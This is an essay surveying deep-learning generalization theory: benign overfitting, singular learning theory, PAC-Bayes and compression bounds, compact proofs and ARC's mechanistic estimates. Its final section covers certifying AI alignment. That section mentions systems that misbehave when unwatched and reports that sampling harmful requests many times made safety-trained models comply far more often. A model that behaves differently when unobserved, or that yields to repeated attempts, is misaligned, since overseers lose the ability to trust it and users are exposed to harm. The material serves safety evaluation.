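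The weak features also absorb a little of the true pattern, because training prefers small weights. The useful weights keep a fraction of about n/(n + T) of their size, where T is the total variance of the weak features. Here T is 1, so they lose 0.1%. Other spectra give worse results:

| Weak features | Total weak variance | Loss in the useful weights | Error added by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 1 | under 0.1% | about 9σ² |
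| 2,000 | 1 | under 0.1% | about σ² |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.011σ² |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 0.004σ² |

Overfitting is benign only with a million weak features and a total weak variance of 1. With 1,100 weak features, the model barely has room to store the noise, and its weights become huge. With a total weak variance of 1,000, the model misses half the signal. The blog essay *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* states that most of the variance has to lie in few directions compared with the number of examples, but the data must be diffuse enough that the noise doesn't overpower the signal.

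The calculation also covers the random-label experiment. Shuffling the labels turns all their variance into noise. The smallest weights still fit the labels exactly, but they now predict slightly worse than always guessing the average label. The calculation also predicts that the error falls as the number of features grows beyond the number of examples, as the first three rows show. With fewer features than examples, the error usually falls at first and then rises as the number of features approaches the number of examples. The error therefore falls twice over the whole curve, a pattern called double descent, which researchers have observed in linear models, kernel methods and deep networks.

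The training error is zero in every row of the table, and it is also zero with shuffled labels. The good cases differ from the bad ones in the true covariance, the noise level and the rule behind the labels, none of which a developer knows.

### Networks that learn their features

In the regression example, the features exist before training starts. A neural network computes its own features in its hidden layers and changes them as it learns.

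A network can stay close to the linear case if its weights hardly move. Its output is then nearly its starting output plus a sum of the weight changes, each multiplied by the output's gradient at the starting point. These gradients act as fixed features, and theorists call this lazy training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When the network's output is multiplied by 30, tiny weight changes are enough to lower the loss, so the hidden weights barely move. When it is multiplied by 0.1, the weights have to grow, and they turn towards the directions that the three-unit network uses. A similar choice arises in very wide networks. Dividing the final layer's weights by the square root of the width gives lazy training in the limit of infinite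 width, while dividing by the width itself lets the network learn features.

Lazy networks are easy to analyse, but Simon and colleagues point out that predictions based on them often overestimate how many examples a network needs. On some tasks where the label depends on only a few directions of the input, networks that learn features provably need fewer examples than any lazy network. Zhao similarly notes that a theorem about lazy training may explain why training converges but leave feature learning unexplained.

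Benign overfitting has the same difficulty. When features change during training, their spectrum depends on the labels and the optimizer, so nobody can tell from the raw data whether fitting noise will hurt generalization. According to the essay, it is unclear how much of the intuition from linear models applies in this case.

Deep linear networks capture part of what lazy training leaves out. They have several layers but no nonlinear steps. The smallest one multiplies its input by two weights, *u* and *v*, and has to learn a target slope *s*. If both weights start at the same small value and follow the gradient of (s − uv)²/2 in tiny steps, their product *a* obeys

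da/dt = 2a(s − a).

A model with a single weight would obey da/dt = s − a. Starting near zero, it gets halfway to any target s at about time 0.69. The two-weight model learns large targets much sooner than small ones. Starting from *a* = 0.001, it gets halfway to a slope of 10 at time 0.46 and halfway to a slope of 1 at time 3.45.

In 2014, Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that a whole deep linear network splits into independent components of this kind, given suitable inputs and starting weights. It therefore learns the strongest patterns in the data first. If the noise is mainly in the weak components, stopping training after the network learns the strong components but before it learns the weak ones keeps the signal and leaves out the noise. Nonlinear networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. But a deep linear network can only compute a linear function of its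 input, and Simon and colleagues say no unified framework yet covers models that are nonlinear in both their weights and their inputs.

### Typical learning curves

A physicist who studies a gas calculates the pressure that almost all arrangements of its molecules produce, rather than a bound that holds for every arrangement. Since the 1980s, some physicists have treated learning the same way. They assume a distribution of data and a training method, then derive a learning curve, which gives the expected error for each number of training examples.

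A toy class of two million models shows how this differs from a uniform convergence bound. Half have a population risk of 1%, and the other half guess at random, so their risk is 50%. A learner sees ten examples with yes-or-no labels, discards every model that makes a mistake, and picks one of the rest at random. A good model remains with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and a guessing model with probability 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. On average, about 904,000 good models and 977 guessing models remain. The learner picks a guessing model about once in 930 attempts, so its expected risk is about 1.05%.

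A uniform guarantee, which holds with high probability for every model with no training errors, has to cover the models that generalize badly too, so it can't bound the risk below 50%. The typical-case result also leaves out a small share of datasets, but it leaves out the rare models that the learner is unlikely to pick as well.

PAC-Bayes bounds also average over models. With a prior that treats all two million models alike, the divergence is only about 0.8 nats, and the bound at 95% confidence is about 43%, still far above 1.05%. The gap arises because the bound uses only the results on ten examples, while the average-case calculation uses the models' actual risks.

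For linear regression and lazy networks, physicists and statisticians have derived learning curves for almost any target. Let vᵢ be the variance of the features along direction *i* of their spectrum, and tᵢ the part of the label's variance that comes from that direction. If training fits *n* examples exactly, it learns a fraction

ℓᵢ = vᵢ/(vᵢ + κ)

of the target in each direction, where κ is the number that makes all the fractions add up to *n*. The expected squared error on new data is then approximately

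(σ² + Σ(1 − ℓᵢ)² tᵢ) / (1 − Σℓᵢ²/n).

The examples thus provide *n* units of learning, and directions with more variance get more of them. The numerator contains the noise and the part of the target the model has not learned. The denominator adds the harm from fitting noise. For the spectra in the table above, it gives the listed noise figures. Simon and colleagues report that such predictions match the measured test performance of linearized networks.

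The formula can also explain why error often falls as a power of the amount of data. Suppose direction *i* contributes to the target in proportion to i^(−1.5), and *n* examples are enough to learn roughly the first *n* directions. The remaining directions then contribute an error proportional to n^(−0.5), so four times as much data halves the error. Large language models follow power laws too, but according to Simon and colleagues, no theory can reliably predict the exponents from the data and architecture across realistic settings.

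A developer could estimate the spectrum and the target from a sample and use the formula to make a forecast. Like the disagreement rate between two networks, the forecast might be accurate, but it would have no stated probability of failure. It would also depend on the assumption that the network trains lazily.

### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory studies how the shape of the loss around a solution affects learning. It assumes a Bayesian learner, which begins with a prior over weights. After *n* examples, the learner gives each setting of the weights a probability proportional to its prior probability times exp(−nL), where L is its average log loss on those examples. The free energy F of a region of weights is minus the logarithm of the sum of these products over the region, so the region with the lowest free energy has the highest probability. For large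 *n*,

F ≈ n·L + λ ln n,

where L is now the lowest loss in the region and λ is its learning coefficient.

The learning coefficient λ measures how quickly the set of good weights shrinks as the maximum allowed loss is lowered. When ε is small, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ. Weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by an ε much larger than 1/n contribute little to the sum, because exp(−nε) is tiny. The remaining weights have a volume of about n^(−λ), so the sum is about exp(−nL)·n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm of this gives the formula for F.

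If the loss rises with the square of the distance in each of *p* directions, the good weights form a ball whose radius is proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(p/2), so λ is p/2. A direction in which the loss doesn't change adds nothing to λ. The network with two weights has such a direction, because doubling *u* and halving *v* leaves the product unchanged. Its λ is therefore ½ instead of 1 when the target slope isn't zero. If a hidden unit always outputs zero, its outgoing weights can also change without affecting the loss. Theorists call this degeneracy, and large networks have a lot of it.

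The free energy also gives the expected error. If the learner averages its predictions over all weights according to their probability, its expected log loss on the next example is the expected increase in F from adding that example, about L + λ/n. For a network with a million weights trained on 50,000 examples, the classical value λ = 500,000 makes the excess loss, λ/n, 10 nats. If degeneracy reduces λ to 500, the excess is 0.01 nats.

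The 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* uses the formula to explain sudden changes in what a model learns. Suppose one solution has λ = 10 and another has λ = 50 but a loss that is 0.01 nats lower. The second has the lower free energy only when 0.01n exceeds 40 ln n, at about 43,000 examples. With 10,000 examples, the simpler solution's free energy is 268 nats lower, so it has practically all the probability. Near 43,000 examples, the probability shifts rapidly to the second solution.

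Researchers can't calculate λ directly for a large network, so they estimate it by sampling. They let the weights wander at random near a trained solution, with a pull towards low loss, and record how far the average loss rises. In the quadratic case, each direction that affects the loss adds the same amount to the rise and flat directions add nothing, so the rise measures how many directions affect the loss. The same procedure works on a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and repeating it during training shows how λ changes. The estimate describes only the region near the chosen solution, and it can be wrong if the random walk samples that region poorly.

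The main objection is that developers train networks by gradient descent, not by Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner takes every region of weights into account, however hard it is to reach, whereas gradient descent follows one path from one starting point and may never reach the most probable region. The speaker accepts this gap and proposes treating Bayesian learning as an idealized model whose predictions researchers then test on networks trained by gradient descent.

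In some simple cases, gradient descent demonstrably generalizes differently from a method that favours solutions with a large volume. That method draws random weights until some of them fit the data. In matrix factorization, a common test case for theorists, models found this way provably generalize worse as the network gets wider, and gradient descent does better. Greater depth, however, improves the models found by random drawing.

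Even for a Bayesian learner, the formula doesn't fully explain generalization. It shows that learning favours degenerate solutions, but not why they should be the right ones for photographs or text. The speaker answers that networks learn algorithms, and that λ resembles the length of the program a network has learned. This may be right, but it doesn't explain why real tasks have short programs in the form that networks use.

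The formula also gives no certificate. It is an approximation for large *n*, with no stated error for the developer's sample. It predicts the loss of an average over many settings of the weights, not the loss of the one setting that gradient descent produced. An estimate of λ also cannot serve as the code length in a compression bound.

### Is a scientific theory of deep learning in sight?

Simon and colleagues argue that a theory is emerging from work of this kind, and call it learning mechanics. It describes training through aggregate quantities, such as the loss or the curvature of the loss surface, and aims to predict the average case accurately instead of bounding the worst case. They are optimistic partly because researchers know the exact rules by which a network learns and can record every weight and gradient. The difficulty, in their view, is that these rules have complex consequences.

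One of their examples concerns the learning rate η. On a loss surface with curvature *h*, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh, so once *h* exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. In networks trained on the full dataset at every step, the largest curvature usually rises to about 2/η and then stays there. Theorists have since explained why it stays there, and can closely predict the path of the weights. Another success is the theory of wide networks that learn features, which yields scaling rules that let developers tune the learning rate on a small model and use nearly the same value for a much larger one.

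Both successes concern training and leave generalization unexplained. In *Thoughts on learning mechanics* (2026), a researcher in the field who likes the programme says he has a good grasp of what optimizers do, but not of why some lead to better generalization than others. He doubts the popular idea that flat solutions generalize better because they are flat, and suspects that flatness is a proxy for some more basic property. He also has not found a satisfying theory of data, which would explain what makes real data learnable.

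In *Quick paper review* (2026), a sceptic questions how much the programme would explain even if it succeeded. He sees a stronger case for some theory than for a broad or useful one. He says the field has mostly derived facts that experimenters already knew. He accepts the scaling rules as an exception, but thinks developers could have found them by experiment or with simple toy models. He also objects that learning mechanics doesn't try to identify the algorithm that a particular network has learned. Simon and colleagues leave that task to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of trained networks. They compare that field to biology and their own programme to physics.

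The same critic wrote *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026), about the random-label experiment. In the discussion that followed, he called for more research on theory, but said a new approach should offer a clear insight that the old one lacked. He credited singular learning theory with two such insights, that the old theory used the wrong notion of generalization and that it ignored degeneracy. *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*, a series of posts, also argues that a useful theory will probably build on singular learning theory.

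A commenter defended the existing work by comparing it to physics before the Second World War, when physicists had the tools to explain only fragments of how the sun works but were on the right track. The critic replied that physicists by then knew what the sun is made of and where its energy comes from, and that deep learning theory has only very rudimentary counterparts to either. After more reading and discussion, he became slightly more positive about the theory of wide networks that learn features.

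Scaling exponents can make this dispute more concrete. An exponent is a single number that depends on the data, and possibly on the architecture and optimizer, so a theory that predicted it before training would have to get a lot right. Simon and colleagues call such a prediction a decisive test for any theory of scaling laws, and *Thoughts on learning mechanics* also says that success would show that theorists have found the right concepts.

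## Can one result both certify and explain?

The held-out bound certifies a model without explaining why it generalizes, while the learning-curve formula for linear models explains why they generalize without certifying them. A single result could do both if the quantity that makes a bound small were also the reason the model generalizes. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that compression and PAC-Bayes bounds have always met this condition, and that deep learning never required rethinking generalization.

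### Compression as the explanation

Wilson, who helped derive the bounds for compute-optimal language models, starts from the compression bound. Ideally, the bound's penalty would use the model's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the model. Nobody can compute that length, but the size of any compressed file containing the model gives an upper limit.

On this account, large networks generalize because they are flexible enough to fit the data and the solutions they find are compressible. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues proposed that any good measure of generalization must distinguish natural labels from random ones, and the compression bound does. Wilson adds that recent bounds get tighter as models grow. Later work on requential coding supports this further, because the gap it certifies shrinks with scale.

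The compression bound depends on the file size of the finished network, so it replaces the question of why the network generalizes with the question of why it is compressible. This is progress, because anyone can measure compressibility without new data, but the bound doesn't explain why training finds compressible networks.

Wilson answers with what he calls soft inductive biases, which keep every model available but prefer some of them. A hard bias excludes some models, as when a statistician allows only straight lines. His main example of a soft bias is a high-order polynomial with coefficients w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on, trained to fit the data while keeping the penalty Σγʲwⱼ² small, for some γ above 1. With γ = 2, a coefficient of 1 on *x* adds 2 to the penalty, and the same coefficient on *x*¹⁰ adds 1,024. Training returns a line if the data lie on one, but the polynomial can still fit pure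 noise by using its high powers. On three regression problems of differing complexity, a 15th-order polynomial with this kind of penalty did at least as well as both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalized 15th-order one, whatever the amount of training data.

The polynomial's training objective includes a term that favors simplicity. Networks are usually trained without such a term, and Wilson suggests that their size supplies the preference instead. A solution is flat if changing its weights slightly hardly raises the loss. Flat solutions are easier to compress because their weights need less precision. As a network gains parameters, the volume of flat solutions can grow exponentially, until they far outnumber the solutions that fit the data but generalize badly.

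The evidence for this includes measurements of effective dimensionality. This is the sum of λ/(λ + α) over all directions in the space of weights, where λ is the curvature of the loss in a direction and α is a constant. With α = 1, a direction with curvature 99 counts as 0.99 and one with curvature 0.01 counts as about 0.01, so the sum is roughly the number of directions that the data determine. After training, larger networks had lower effective dimensionality than smaller ones.

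If good solutions are that common, the optimizer matters less than many theorists believe. Wilson cites experiments in which gradient descent on the full dataset did nearly as well as stochastic gradient descent, and others in which randomly guessing weights until some fit the data gave competitive results. He concludes that an optimizer would have to be "actively adversarial" to find a bad solution. He accepts that the biases of stochastic gradient descent can improve generalization, but argues that respectable generalization doesn't depend on them.

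This claim does not hold in general, because in matrix factorization, wide networks found by random guessing do worse than trained ones. Wilson also calls it a "fascinating open question" why larger models have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions. The first step of his argument, that a model generalizes if it fits the data and has a short description, is a theorem. The second step, that large trained networks have short descriptions, is supported by measurements. His explanation of why training produces such networks is only a partly supported conjecture.

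The theorem also gives up tightness. His example of a tight bound is a certificate of 16.6% error on CIFAR-10, from the 2022 work by Lotfi and colleagues. Zhang and Louis pointed out that much of each bound in that work is the compressed network's own training error. A bound computed on held-out data would be tighter.

### How easily a random network fits the data

If flat, simple solutions dominate by volume, a network with random weights should be much more likely to fit real labels than to fit random labels. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) turns the probability of fitting the labels into a bound. This bound held up best in the stability tests by Zhang and Louis.

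It is a PAC-Bayes bound with a particular posterior. Let the prior be the distribution of randomly initialized networks, and let *p* be the probability that such a network labels all *n* training examples correctly. Bayesians call *p* the marginal likelihood. For the posterior, keep only the networks that fit and discard the rest. Every remaining network is then 1/*p* times as probable as before, so the divergence between posterior and prior is ln(1/*p*). The training error is zero, and the kl form of the PAC-Bayes bound becomes

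−ln(1 − R) ≤ (ln(1/p) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n,

where R is the average population risk of the networks that fit. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove a version that holds with high probability for a single network drawn from the posterior.

With two classes, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound on the true error is 9.6% if a random network fits the labels with probability e^(−1000). There are 2^10,000 ways to label the examples, and their probabilities add up to 1, so a random labelling almost never has a probability much above 2^(−10,000). At that probability the bound is 50%, which is the true error of guessing.

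The bound also follows the learning curve, which can be seen by adding the examples one at a time. Of the networks that fit the first *k* examples, a certain share also get the next one right. The probability *p* is the product of these shares. When errors are small, ln(1/*p*)/*n* is therefore roughly the average error over all training sets from size 0 to *n*. If the error falls as one over the square root of the number of examples, this average is twice the final error, so the bound falls at the correct rate but stays at about twice the error. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that, for large training sets, the bound is optimal up to a constant factor whenever the learning curve follows a power law.

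They tested the bound in more than 1,000 experiments, with 19 architectures and five image datasets, and judged it by seven requirements. It should respond correctly to the complexity of the data, the size of the training set, the architecture and the optimizer, and it should be non-vacuous, efficient to compute and rigorous. They report that it meets the first three requirements and is non-vacuous, and that they could also use it to estimate the exponents of learning curves. They call the results on efficiency and rigour promising but inconclusive. They note that the bound doesn't capture the effects of the optimizer or of a network's width.

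This is probably the closest that any bound for image classifiers has come to both certifying and explaining, but the theorem covers networks drawn at random from those that fit the training data, whereas developers train by gradient descent. To certify their networks, one would have to show that gradient descent selects each function about as often as random drawing does, and also limit the error in the estimate of *p*, which comes from an infinite-width approximation. The bound gains explanatory power by giving up a strict guarantee for the network in use. It also leaves open why random networks favour the labels that occur in real data, a question much like the one Wilson faces.

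### Splitting the gap into three parts

In self-supervised learning, a network first learns a representation without labels, for example by learning to recognize when two altered images come from the same photograph. A simple classifier, often a linear one, then learns to predict labels from that representation. *For self-supervised learning, Rationality implies generalization, provably* (Bansal, Kaplun and Barak, 2020) bounds the generalization gap of such classifiers using an argument about how they respond to wrong labels.

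Suppose a developer replaces 5% of the training labels with random classes, retrains the model, and compares its predictions on the training images with the true labels. The gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new images then splits into three parts.

- **Robustness** is the drop in training accuracy caused by the wrong labels.
- **Memorization** is the accuracy on all training images after the corruption, minus the accuracy on the images whose labels the developer replaced.
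- **Rationality** is the accuracy on those images minus the accuracy on new images.

The three differences add up to the whole gap because the intermediate terms cancel. The following invented figures illustrate how differently two kinds of model can behave with ten classes.

| Accuracy measured against true labels | Simple classifier on a fixed representation | Network that memorizes every label |
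|---|---|---|
| Training images, original labels | 91% | 100% |
| Training images, 5% of labels replaced | 90% | 95.5% |
| Only the images with replaced labels | 88.5% | 10% |
| New images | 88% | 93% |

For the simple classifier, the parts are 1, 1.5 and 0.5 percentage points, which add up to a gap of 3. For the memorizing network, they are 4.5, 85.5 and −83, which add up to 7. The −83 is the rationality term, but the bound relies only on that term being not much above zero, so it allows for a gap of 90 points. The method therefore works for self-supervised models but not for networks trained end to end on labels.

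Bansal and colleagues prove that the generalization gap tends to zero if the complexity of the simple classifier is small compared with the number of examples, provided that training is robust and rational. The complexity of the representation doesn't matter, even if the network learned it from the same images, because it learned it without the labels. Only the simple classifier can memorize the labels, and it has too little capacity to do so. The bound is non-vacuous for several well-known methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

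The rationality condition requires that training on an image with a wrong label not improve the prediction for that image compared with leaving it out. If a training procedure violated this condition, its user could improve the prediction for a new image by adding it to the training set with a random label and retraining. Bansal and colleagues find that the condition holds widely across standard architectures. But measuring it takes held-out labelled images, and a developer who has those can compute a held-out bound. Without them, the certificate depends on assuming that the condition, which others have checked on other models, also holds for the developer's model.

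The explanation also covers only the gap between training and test accuracy. A useless representation could give 12% accuracy on training images and 10% on new ones, and all three parts of the gap would be small. The explanation doesn't address the separate and arguably more interesting question of why self-supervised training produces representations that let a linear classifier find the right answer.

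### Disagreement between networks

Nagarajan predicted test error from how often two networks disagree on unlabelled images, a method that requires neither a simple classifier nor a prior. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues strengthened an earlier observation by showing that the two networks can share training data and differ only in the randomness of training. They traced the match between disagreement and error to calibration.

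Suppose a training method can produce many different networks, and for some group of images, 80% of them answer "cat" and 20% answer "dog". Two of these networks, chosen at random, disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. If 80% of the images really show cats, the networks are calibrated as a group, and a random network mistakes a cat for a dog or a dog for a cat with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%. If only 60% of the images show cats, the error rises to 44%, but the disagreement stays at 32%. In the worst case, all the networks give the same wrong answer and never disagree.

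Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, reproduced the work and simplified its proofs. They found that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement increases, which is when a user most needs the estimate. Checking calibration on a new dataset also requires labels, which the method was meant to avoid.

The estimate is numerically accurate but comes with no guarantee. Whether it explains generalization is harder to settle. It explains nothing under Nagarajan's information rule, because it uses unlabelled images that the training algorithm never received. Yet it revealed a link between calibration and generalization that nobody could have found from a held-out score, which is a good reason for Nagarajan's own doubts about the rule. Still, calibration, like compressibility, is a property of the finished networks that itself needs explaining, so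 the link leaves open why the networks are calibrated.

### Compact proofs

Another line of work explains what one trained network does, instead of why a training method succeeds. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned such explanations into proofs of accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers, which differed only in random seed, to return the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the possible inputs.

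Each network has a single attention head, which weights the four numbers and combines information from them accordingly. Gross and colleagues found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of a number one smaller, and that the network then mostly copies whatever the head attends to. It therefore usually outputs the largest number. The order of the numbers has almost no effect.

To prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy, they write a program that takes any network of this architecture and returns a number, and they prove mathematically that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. Running the program on one network's weights completes the proof. They measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in this run.

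The simplest program tries all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. Shorter proofs use the explanation to skip cases. For example, the output depends on a weighted average over the numbers that the head reads. If the network answers correctly when all the smaller numbers before the last position are replaced with copies of one of them, whichever one is chosen, then it also answers correctly on the original input. The program therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three distinct numbers. Even shorter proofs treat large groups of inputs together and assume the worst for anything the explanation leaves out.

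Gross and colleagues measure how much an explanation leaves out by counting its unexplained dimensions, the values still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the assumed structure is right. The table gives average results for five of their 102 proof strategies.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Unexplained dimensions | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 1 billion | 99.9% |
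| Check inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Group inputs by their size pattern | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 8,000 | 34.9% |
| Also simplify the attention calculation | 2 million | 4,000 | 31.6% |

More understanding made shorter proofs possible, but the shorter proofs gave looser bounds. Understanding can also recover some of the lost tightness, as in the refinement that doubles the certified accuracy in the middle of the table. When a program adds the worst cases of two components, it may combine worst cases that can't occur on the same input. If we know which input each component mainly depends on, the program can rule out many of these combinations.

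The tightness of the bound also depends on how faithful the explanation is to the network. Several proofs replace the attention calculation with its main component, which represents only the size of each number. In networks where this component was more dominant, proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds. For the proof strategy with the clearest relationship, dominance accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness.

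According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), compact proofs can be used to grade explanations. The tightness of the bound measures accuracy, and the length of the proof measures simplicity. Both measures are necessary because the proof that tries every input has the best bound but, like a held-out certificate, contains no understanding, which becomes useful only when the proof must be short.

These certificates are stronger than any of the statistical ones because they hold with certainty and involve no sample. This is possible because the input distribution is known exactly, with every sequence of four integers equally likely. Nobody can write down the exact distribution of photographs or users' requests. The networks are also small, with one layer and no nonlinear units besides attention. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insight, since ordinary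 interpretability methods had already supplied the explanation.

Gross and colleagues expect the main obstacle in larger networks to be small errors with no known structure. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 effects, each of size 0.01. If the effects are independent, they will typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1. When they simplified each matrix in the attention calculation separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound became trivial. There may be no short proof that such errors cancel, even when they do. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of the typical case.

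### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, is developing such estimates. It used to call them heuristic explanations and now mostly calls them mechanistic estimates. ARC aims to deduce a particular network's average loss from its weights, assuming that quantities are independent unless there is a known reason they are not. A better explanation supplies more of those reasons and should give a better estimate.

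The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a report on its work in 2025, illustrates the difference between deduction and sampling. Suppose a rough analysis of a network predicts an average output of 0, but the network returns 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate would change only the contribution of those 100 inputs, which is negligible if there are billions of others. It would then stay near 0 until someone found a structural reason for the network to return 1 on other inputs too.

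ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates can always compete with sampling. Sampling estimates a network's average output by running it on N random inputs, with a mean squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. According to the conjecture, every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that a fixed algorithm can use to match that error in about the same computing time. An explanation could do this trivially by just stating the average, so ARC requires the same explanation to work for many related questions chosen at random.

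An algorithm has to be able to use the explanation, but a human need not understand it. ARC expects that it may be as large and as incomprehensible as the network itself. Some readers will doubt that this counts as an explanation. It would support predictions about cases nobody has tried, which is one thing people want from an explanation, but it would not give anyone insight in the usual sense.

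Results on trained networks are still limited to tiny ones. *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained models that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in early 2026, includes networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest one ARC discusses handles two numbers and has ten parameters. Its output has six linear pieces. On four, comparing the two coefficients shows that the answer is always right. On the other two, the answer is right unless the numbers are nearly equal. ARC used the size of this exception to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

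ARC also judges whether an explanation is complete, using a standard called surprise accounting. It adds up, in bits, how unlikely each fact in the explanation would be by chance and any surprise that remains in the result. For the ten-parameter network, the signs and sizes of the parameters account for 14 bits, four comparisons between coefficients for 4, and the near equality on two pieces for 22. The total of 40 bits is plausibly no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights, so ARC regards the network as fully understood.

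The largest model that ARC more or less understands has 32 parameters. ARC has also made a serious attempt to understand one with 432, which takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. Five of its 16 hidden units compute running maxima, mostly with particular inputs left out. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand with 99% accuracy. But most of the other units are densely connected, and ARC could not turn its partial understanding into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy. Sampling 10,000 inputs would give that accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on this model using the same amount of compute.

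Untrained networks are easier to analyze. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Its method describes each layer's activations by their means, covariances and higher-order correlations, and calculates how these change from layer to layer without running the network on any input. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling over a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100, and its advantage was larger for rarer events.

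The accompanying theorem shows that, for small enough target errors, the method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. It assumes polynomial activation functions and bounds the average error over random choices of the weights, not the error for each network. So even for the networks it covers, the method provides estimates without certifying them. The weights are also random, so there is no learned behaviour to explain. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC describes the result as part of the "base case" of an argument by induction, in which the later steps would follow the changes made by training. ARC also acknowledges there that practical use depends on handling trained networks.

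People in and around the Alignment Research Center (ARC) disagree about how near that is. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who had returned to ARC said that it had much clearer answers to most of the open questions in 2026 than a year earlier. ARC has also announced a contest for better estimates on random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes. But *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account from mid-2026, concedes that "mechanistic" still has no clear definition. It also says that ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding structure in a trained model and using it to improve an estimate. It says that good examples on simple models would be a major success, and that continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag".

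## Which of the two would a guarantee of alignment need?

Most of the certificates so far limit an average, such as the error rate on new photographs or the log loss per token. Someone deciding whether to release an AI system has the narrower question of how often it will do something seriously harmful once people use it.

### What the guarantee would assert

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) defines alignment by what a system is trying to do. Nobody can observe that directly, so a testable guarantee has to concern behaviour. It might state, with 95% confidence, that the system behaves in a specified harmful way in at most a fraction ε of the situations it meets in use. If those situations include unsupervised ones, the guarantee also rules out a system that often misbehaves when nobody is watching.

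"This system" means fixed weights, instructions and tools, so the developer needs a new guarantee after further training. A person or a program has to judge whether the system behaved "harmfully", and the guarantee covers only what that judge can recognize. If the judge misses three in ten harmful outputs, the true rate of harmful outputs is 43% higher than the reported rate.

The share ε has to be far smaller than the error rates in earlier certificates. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a model that produces a harmful output once in a million queries, and answers a million queries a day, averages one harmful output a day. The chance of at least one on any given day is 63%. For a 95% chance of a year without any, the rate would have to be about one in seven billion.

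"In use" is the hardest part to specify. Users may send requests unlike any in the tests, and an agent (a system that acts over many steps) partly determines its later inputs through its actions.

### The case for certificates

A developer deploys one model from one training run, whereas an explanation of a training method usually describes typical runs. In the toy class of two million models, about one run in 930 returned a model that guessed at random. The low expected risk would not help a developer who got such a model. Testing it on a hundred held-out examples would almost certainly reveal the problem.

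The problem is worse for rare harms. Suppose theorists proved that a training method produces models whose failure rate averages one in a million. One run in a hundred could still produce a model that fails once in 10,000 attempts, or one run in a million could produce a model that always fails. A certificate applies to the specific model the developer has, and it holds even if nobody knows why that model behaves well.

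For such a certificate, the developer needs about 3/p independent trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of *p* with 95% confidence. A system with that failure rate has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of passing *n* such trials, which falls to 0.05 when *n* is about ln(20)/p, or 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without failure | Effect of that rate at a million queries a day |
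|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 harmful outputs a day |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1 harmful output a day |
| 1 in 7 billion | 21 billion | 95% chance of none in a year |

Hoeffding's inequality would require 1.5 trillion trials for a margin of one in a million, because its bound does not depend on how rare the failures are. The 3 million trials are enough only if all of them succeed, and with one failure the developer needs 4.7 million in total.

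A large developer can afford to run 3 million short prompts. But for an agent, each independent trial is a whole task. If a task takes an hour, 3 million of them take about 340 years of running time, although the developer can run many copies at once. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in a thousand, people also have to check 3,000 false alarms. The last row of the table would take 58 years of the system's own traffic.

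### Assumptions in place of trials

Researchers have looked for ways to measure rare failures with fewer trials. Angell and colleagues began by showing how much a single trial per prompt can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when they always took the most likely next token. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

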